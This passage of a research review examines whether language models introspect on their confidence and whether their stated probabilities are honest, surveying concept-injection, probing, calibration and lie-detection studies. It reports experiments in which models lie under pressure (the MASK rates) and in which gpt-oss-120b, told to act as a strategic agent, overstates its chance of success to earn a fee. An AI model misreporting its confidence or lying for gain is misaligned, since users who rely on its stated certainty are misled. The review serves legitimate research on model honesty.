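Language models also use clues that are visible to others when they state their confidence. The ownership bias shows this: placing an answer the model had never chosen in its own turn of the conversation raised its confidence in that answer. This should not have happened if stated confidence came only from observing how the model had arrived at its answer.

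### Detecting an injected concept

The best-known positive evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher plants a concept in a model's activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested Claude models made by his employer, Anthropic. To represent text in capital letters, for instance, he recorded the activations for a prompt in capitals and subtracted those for a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and associated it with loudness or shouting. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified the concept about 20% of the time. According to Ferrara, the production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

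Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, the influence must not pass through text the model has already written, and the model must represent the state internally before reporting it. In the experiments, the prompt contained no sign of the injected concept, and the model often reported an injection before its own text could have revealed one. This supports the first three criteria, but Lindsey acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth is only indirect.

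In another experiment, he tested whether a model could recognise its own intentions. He inserted the unrelated word "bread" into Opus 4.1's response and asked about it in the next turn. The model called the word an accident. When he also added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have drawn on its earlier activations.

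Singh and colleagues question what detecting an injection shows. Lindsey's main test had only normal and injected trials, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was unusual, without recognising that anyone had altered its activations. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open-weight models and added a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it in every response. The table shows how often two of the models reported an injected thought when the only other option was that nothing had happened.

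| What the researchers did | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| Injected a concept | 10.9% | 35.8% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 48.5% | 32.9% |

Gemma reported an injection far more often after a manipulated prompt than after a real injection. The only options were "injected thought" and "nothing", and a model told to obsess over sushi might reasonably choose the first, so this is not clearly a mistake. Singh and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which models could report a manipulated prompt, but the models still failed to distinguish the two manipulations reliably.

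With one wording of the three-option test, however, Llama 3.1 70B weakly distinguished injections from manipulated prompts. It reported an injection in 40.2% of injected trials and 17.3% of trials with a manipulated prompt. Among the trials where it reported some manipulation, it chose injection 52% of the time after an injection and 38% after a manipulated prompt. Results varied widely between concepts. Singh and colleagues also accept that a model could represent its own state without knowing where that state came from. Failing to identify the source therefore doesn't rule out second-order computation, although their experiment shows that detecting an injection isn't sufficient evidence of it.

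### Mechanisms behind accurate reports

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) made the task more specific. Each prompt contained ten labelled tokens. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to give the label of the altered token or answer "none". Averaged over six sets of labels, Llama 3.1 8B located 44% of injections, Qwen3 4B 54% and Gemma 3 12B 66%. Guessing among the ten tokens would locate 10%. These figures come from concepts the researchers had selected because the models located them well. Llama also named a token in 37% of trials without an injection.

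The answers depended on two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The 32 "gate" heads influenced whether the models reported a change, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer influenced which token they named. When the gate heads received outputs from an injection at one token and the router heads received outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' token in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' token in 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads reduced reports of a change even when the router heads still had information about its location.

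This is good evidence that an internal change causes the report through an identifiable mechanism. The model also has to locate the change, which requires more than a general sense that something is wrong. But a detector at each position, with a pointer to the one that responds most strongly, could give the same answers without representing the model's processing as such. These detectors would have to respond to more than vector length, because the model did not correctly locate random vectors of the same length. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal change can count as introspection under Lindsey's criteria, so their disagreement with Singh and colleagues is partly about the definition of introspection.

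The random-vector result also helps to reconcile this study with Ferrara's. Both tested Llama 3.1 8B, which located injected concepts well above chance in this study but failed to detect changes in Ferrara's. Zou and colleagues added meaningful concepts at a layer and strength chosen to make them easy to locate, whereas Ferrara disrupted the computation without selecting changes that the models could report. Models may be able to detect a concept that doesn't belong in its context but not arbitrary damage. Either way, the evidence bears only indirectly on confidence, because a model's ordinary assessment of an answer is not a foreign concept and a mechanism that detects anomalies would not detect it.

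*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) is closer to the ordinary case. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of fictional characters, each with random hidden preferences over five attributes, but never trained it to describe those preferences. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices matched the intended preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions matched its choices poorly (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

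Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the accurate descriptions came from the same source as the choices by estimating how much each part of the added training weights contributed to each task. They compared 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate self-reporter. The cosine similarity between the contributions to choosing and to describing averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Activating only the parts that mattered most for one task also recovered more of the other task's behaviour in the accurate models. These results support a common cause for choice and report, but the two groups overlapped, and the researchers note that an accurate model with low similarity could be a "correct confabulator", whose description is true for unrelated reasons.

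The study concerns stable preferences, not confidence in a particular answer, but its method could also apply to confidence. Researchers could test whether the components that set a model's stated confidence also determine whether it submits an answer or abstains. If they do, the stated confidence and the decision probably have a common source. That result would support a causal link, but it could occur without the model representing its own confidence.

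### Stated confidence under each definition

Under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, the evidence supports introspection in some cases. The swap experiments on Gemma 3 27B show that an internal state helps cause the stated number, and difficulty can't explain their effect because the question and answer stayed the same. Whether the report is accurate depends on what it describes. Read literally, an 85% chance that York is right is a claim about York, so it can be wrong without the model being wrong about its own state. Stated confidence is more accurate as a report of commitment, since in Kumaran's tests it usually predicted the models' later choices better than it predicted correctness.

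Privileged access is harder to establish. On factual questions, the small advantage of a model's own probe shows that its activations contain some private information, but not that the model uses this information when it states its confidence. The model could also judge how sure it is by reconsidering the answer, as any other reader could. Singh and colleagues mention a similar philosophical account of human self-knowledge, in which people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. A direct test would be to give an equally capable model the same question, answer and reasoning text, and ask it to predict whether the first model will submit the answer or abstain. The first model's stated confidence would show privileged access if it predicted that choice better than the other model did.

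Other self-reports give mixed results on this kind of test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts two findings. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues compared models' judgements of grammar with the probabilities the models gave to sentences, and found that a model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. Binder and colleagues raise a simple explanation for their positive result, which is that a model could internally produce the answer it would give and then read off the property in question. This would count as privileged access, since an outsider can't run the same computation from the text alone, but the model would be answering the question without representing how it answers.

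Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence for second-order computation. The proposed representation should apply across the relevant cases, the model should use it as information about its own processing, and it should be distinguishable from the clue that triggers it. For confidence, the evidence is strongest on the second criterion, because steering confidence changed how often Gemma 3 27B abstained. The stored assessment also contains information beyond the answer's token probabilities, which a second-order account would predict. But the experiments have not separated a judgement that the answer is a guess from familiarity with its subject. Testing the model on questions it can't answer about famous places would help to separate them, because a representation of guessing should lower its confidence while familiarity should keep it high.

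## What the disagreements show about honesty

Honesty means saying what one believes, so a model that misjudges its own confidence can still be honest when it reports that judgment. The 85 for York could be a misreport or an honest report of a mistaken belief about how confident the model is.

### Honesty about a probability

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the answer the agent considers most likely. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time but wrong on this occasion, a referee who follows them makes an honest but false call. A second referee, who wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes, also makes an honest but false call when he ignores their accurate report and disallows a good goal.

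By this definition, "York" is an honest answer if the model gives York a 40% chance and every other city less. But a question can also ask for the agent's credence in an answer, and Friedl and colleagues note that the definition of honesty must then change. The natural version counts the report as honest when $q = b$, allowing for rounding, where $b$ is the probability the model believes and $q$ is the one it states. If the model said "York, 95%", its answer would still be honest, but its stated probability would not be, because it believes the chance is 40%.

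Calibration compares $q$ with how often the answers are right and does not involve $b$. Suppose a model believes that half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half 30%, and that these beliefs are accurate. Overall, 60% of its answers are right, so if it states 60% every time, it is perfectly calibrated but never states what it believes. Another model might believe that each of its answers has a 95% chance of being right, say so, and be right 40% of the time. That model is honest but badly calibrated, much like the second referee.

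A proper score such as the Brier score rewards honest reports, but Friedl and colleagues point out that an honest model should also report its beliefs after training, when nothing rewards it for doing so. They prove that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee this, even if the feedback is perfect during training. A model that reports its own beliefs and one that reports what the grader would believe can receive the same rewards, and differ only on later questions that the grader would get wrong. Their proof covers factual answers, not stated credences, but the same ambiguity arises when a model's confidence is trained on a grader's verdicts. The model could learn to state the chance that the grader will accept York. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

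### The charge of dishonesty

An accusation that a model misreported its confidence needs four premises:

1. The model believes that its answer has a 40% chance of being right.
2. It says 95%.
3. It could have said 40%.
4. Something other than error explains the difference.

A correctness probe that reads 0.4 is only preliminary evidence for the first premise, because the probe may be measuring how difficult the question is. It would be better evidence if the model acted on the 40%, for example by turning down bets that would be attractive at 95%. If the probe also predicted those choices, it would support the premise.

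The second premise requires the number to mean the chance that the answer is right. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, told 14 models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they had given no substantive answer. The median model did so for only 36% of the questions it declined. Two Claude models mostly gave values such as 0.95, which plausibly expressed their confidence in the decision to decline rather than the confidence the researchers had asked for.

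To support the third premise, that the model was able to report about 40%, the same model should state roughly that figure for the same answer under some other condition. A probe can't show this ability, because activations can contain information that the model is unable to put into a number. Training can get the model to state the figure, but it may also create an ability the model didn't have before.

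The fourth premise requires ruling out poor use of the scale, sensitivity to wording, and a default number that the model gives for everything. The most direct evidence would be that the stated number changes with what the model stands to gain. Pressure might also change the model's internal estimate, so a probe could help by showing that this estimate stayed at 0.4 while the stated number rose. The probe would have to work in conversations with and without that pressure, but Tran's frozen probe became unreliable after a single follow-up message.

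Even these four premises don't quite establish a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition in which a liar also intends the listener to accept the false statement as true.

### Three explanations and how to test them

Suppose the model has an internal estimate of 40% but states 95%. It may have no access to the estimate when it writes the number. It may have learned in training to sound sure. Or it may be misreporting the estimate because a high number serves some goal. The table shows what each explanation predicts when the question and the evidence stay the same.

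| Explanation | Pay for accurate confidence, then for high confidence | Change who reads the number | Alter the internal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | The number never tracks the estimate | Any change is unrelated to the estimate | The number stays the same |
| Habit | The number stays high under both | The number responds to familiar social cues, even with nothing at stake | The number moves a little but stays high |
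| Misreporting for a goal | The number tracks the estimate when accuracy pays, and rises when high confidence pays | The number rises for readers who control the payoff | The number follows when accuracy pays, and less when high confidence pays |

The best test of whether a model can access its internal confidence estimate is to alter that estimate and see whether the model's report changes. To test for misreporting, it is best to change the model's incentive. Changing the audience helps to identify a reporting habit, provided the new reader has no influence on any payoff.

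None of these tests is conclusive alone. A model may ignore rewards because points have no value to it. It may also respond out of habit, since its training text includes many people who oversell when money is at stake. Rewarding low confidence is a useful variation, because a habit of sounding sure would not lead the model to express less confidence.

### Experiments on incentives and audiences

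Few experiments apply any of these tests to stated confidence. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, ran the most direct one. In their game, a user can do a task herself, which always succeeds and leaves her with 0.50 points, or delegate it to an AI agent for a fee of 0.10. Success is worth 1 point, so delegating to an agent with a chance $p$ of success is worthwhile when

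$$p - 0.10 > 0.50, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 0.60$$

The agent earns the fee whether or not it succeeds. The researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b the agent's role in the first of two rounds. They told it that its chance of success was either 0.85 or 0.15, and it had to report one of those two numbers to the user. The model reported 0.85 in 56% of cases when the true chance was 0.15, but reported 0.15 in under 2% of cases when the true chance was 0.85.

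This design nearly guarantees the first three premises, because the prompt gives the true probability and allows the model to repeat it. Error is also an unlikely explanation. The model first wrote down the payoffs it expected from each report, and in 95% of the cases where the totals differed, it chose the report with the higher total.

But the prompt also told the model that it was a strategic agent, that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. The result shows that the model can misreport a known probability when told to pursue a reward, but does not show whether it would do so without those instructions. The rate also varied with the prompt, from 56% to 86% across the five versions the researchers analysed.

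They then gave the same model multiple-choice mathematics questions, once plainly and once inside the game, without telling it its chance of success. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.096 in the plain version and by 0.192 in the game. The difference between its average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones fell from 0.285 to 0.139, so its stated confidence also became a weaker guide to whether an answer was right. The incentive may not fully explain these changes, because the game prompt is much longer and the model also has to predict the user's behaviour. A control could keep the game but pay the agent the same amount whatever the user decides.

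*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state a confidence threshold $t$ and set the penalty for wrong answers to match it, as in the bets described earlier. The proposal is meant for grading, but varying $t$ is another way to vary the incentive, so it could also test honesty. Raising $t$ should make an honest model decline more questions without changing the confidence it states in any given answer. If a model's stated confidence rose just enough to clear each new threshold, there would be reason to suspect that it was misreporting its confidence.

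However, a change in caution could be mistaken for misreporting. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) notes that praising caution or confident brevity can change how many of its errors a model hedges, even when the questions are equally hard.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model's stated confidence depends on its audience. The researchers tested 30 open-weight Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, adding expressions of attitude, such as criticism or approval, before some prompts. These cues raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the probabilities the models gave their answers. This looks more like a habit than a strategy, since the cues offered the models nothing to gain. However, the cues changed the tone of the prompt without changing who the reader was.

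The same study gives some evidence that the habit comes from training. The ECE of stated confidence averaged 0.287 in instruction-tuned models and 0.191 in base models. However, the prompts for base models included two worked examples, while those for instruction-tuned models only described the required format.

There is more evidence on how social pressure changes answers. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites Laban and colleagues' finding that models reversed 46% of their classifications when asked only "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. It also cites Wang and colleagues, who traced this deference to late layers that override a correct internal representation. If a similar override affected stated confidence, it would rule out the simplest version of the no-access explanation, in which the estimate never reaches the layers that produce the number. It would not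 show whether the override came from a habit of agreeing or from a goal.

The steering and swap experiments on Gemma 3 27B show that its stated confidence partly follows an internal assessment. But the confidence prompt in the four-phase study by Kumaran and colleagues mentioned no payoff or reader. Repeating the steering with a reward for high confidence, and again with a reward for accuracy, would show whether the incentive weakens the link between the internal assessment and the stated confidence.

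### Adapting the MASK benchmark to confidence

MASK tests honesty on factual claims. Ren and colleagues wrote more than 1,500 examples, each with a prompt that gives the model a reason to assert something false. They also asked the model about the same claim three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions if the claim was yes-or-no. If the neutral answers agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief. They then counted a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie, but did not count evasion as one.

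Of the ten models whose rates the paper lists, Grok 2 lied most often (63% of examples) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (27%). These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. The more durable finding is that models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

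In some of these lies, the model may be complying with a writing task. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of prompt, which include requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods and to write disinformation. Ren and colleagues assume the intent to mislead is built into the scenarios and do not check each response for it.

A version of MASK for confidence would ask the model for a probability several times neutrally and then under pressure. Two honest estimates can differ, for example 60% and 65%, so an answer under pressure would count as a lie only if it differed from the neutral answers by more than they usually differ from each other. The pressure prompt should also contain no new evidence about the question, a rule MASK already follows.

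This approach treats whatever the model says without pressure as its belief, which is a bigger problem for confidence than for facts. A model that had learned to say 95% in every situation would pass, even if it acted as though its chance of being right were 40%. Detecting this would require another measure of belief, such as bets or a probe.

### Which belief is the model's own

The strategic agent in the confidence game is a role, and roles make it harder to tell what a model believes. A model playing a boastful quiz champion might say it is 95% confident that the answer is York, while the same model answering as an ordinary assistant might say 40%. Saying 95% would be honest when the model speaks as the character, but not when it answers as the assistant.

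von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settle the matter by definition. A model's default belief is what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, which they check with five sampled answers. Anything that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, even if it agrees with the character the model is playing. Their reason is safety: a user who reads a falsehood may be misled whatever produced it. That is a sensible basis for a warning system, but it would also make a liar of an actor on stage.

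They used this definition to test eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception on three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated true answers from false ones well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But the two groups of answers also followed different instructions, which were enough on their own to tell the groups apart. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character's instructions, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44, while two others hardly changed.

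Many of the probes appear to respond to whether an answer follows instructions. In one test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probes compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]". On such questions, seven of the eight probes scored below chance because they favoured the false answer that followed the instruction. The researchers trained a new probe partly on cases where the instructions required a wrong answer, and it scored 1.00 on this test and 0.98 on the characters.

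The data can't show whether even that probe detects belief, because the researchers discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, the default belief is always true, so a probe for truth and a probe for belief would give the same results. The definition is also hard to apply to confidence. Five matching answers are reasonable evidence that a model believes the Earth is round, but they don't establish whether it assigns York a probability of 40% or 70%.

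### Assured wording without intent

One response to these difficulties is to criticise the wording itself, without looking for a hidden belief or intention behind it. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) does this using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a liar tracks the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true and aims only to make an impression. DeVilling argues that training on human ratings produces this indifference, because raters prefer fluent, complete answers to admissions of doubt. One example is a chatbot without access to a clock that gave the exact time in Tokyo and, only after the user objected, admitted that it could not know.

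On this view, good calibration doesn't excuse misleading language. DeVilling imagines a model that has 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, but phrases every one as "The answer is X". Its hidden probabilities are perfectly calibrated, yet its readers can't see them. He proposes comparing how assured a claim sounds with how well the evidence supports it:

$$\Phi = \frac{\text{assurance of the wording}}{\text{support from evidence}}$$

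A claim with an assurance of 0.95 and support of 0.40 has an assurance-to-support ratio of about 2.4, where 1 is ideal. DeVilling acknowledges that nobody yet has a good measure of support, and that his paper makes a conceptual argument without new data.

The central claim, that training leaves models indifferent to truth, is too strong. Raters can often recognise a wrong answer, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards correctness directly. Training with a Brier penalty also rewards models for stating accurate confidence. The higher ECE of instruction-tuned models is consistent with training that pushes them to sound sure, but many models still rank their right answers above their wrong ones in confidence, which they would not do if they ignored the truth completely.

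DeVilling's standard also conflicts with that of Friedl and colleagues. In his example, a model gives a 40% chance to the theory that invasions by the Sea Peoples caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations, and less to each rival theory. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, naming the Sea Peoples is honest because it is the model's best guess. DeVilling thinks it misleads the student who asked, because an unqualified sentence conveys more confidence than a best guess. His objection is convincing where readers expect to be warned when an answer is doubtful, but it would be weak in a quiz, where everyone knows that players guess.

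### A purely behavioural measure

Şenol and colleagues drop belief as well as intent. Their Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ) scores only what a model writes in response to 3,000 questions near the limits of what it could know. A quarter concern invented people and things, a quarter events after the model's training data ends, and a quarter obscure facts. The rest ask for a value that the researchers removed from a document. EHQ combines three scores:

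- Restraint is the share of questions that the model declines or answers with a hedge.
- Avoidance of falsehood is 1 minus the share of unhedged wrong answers.
- Calibration is 1 minus the ECE of stated confidence, counting only unhedged answers.

$$\text{EHQ} = 0.30 \times \text{restraint} + 0.45 \times \text{avoidance} + 0.25 \times \text{calibration}$$

The table shows four of the 14 models.

| Model | Restraint | Avoidance of falsehood | Calibration | EHQ |
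|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

The separate scores are more useful than the total. GPT-5.4-mini rarely declined to answer, but its stated confidence was the second-best calibrated of all 14 models. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined most often and was only moderately well calibrated when it did answer. Of the two, Claude 4.5 Haiku is therefore the better choice for a reader who wants a model to admit ignorance, and GPT-5.4-mini is better for one who wants to rely on its percentages.

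The total is a flawed measure of honesty because a declined question counts towards both of the first two scores. Excluding calibration, declining scores 0.75, a correct answer without a hedge scores 0.45, and a wrong one scores nothing. A model that knows a fact but declines to give it therefore scores higher than one that states it, although withholding it is hardly more honest. Şenol and colleagues describe the weights as their judgement about which failures are most serious, and recommend different weights for medical or legal use.

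The questions also favour caution. No unhedged answer can count as correct for half of them, so a model that hedged everything by reflex would do very well on restraint. The researchers partly address this by restoring the missing values to the documents. The models then found the values almost every time, so a general inability to read off answers does not explain their restraint on the original documents. That control covers only one of the four kinds of question, and a reflexive hedge on an invented name would still look the same as a sincere one.
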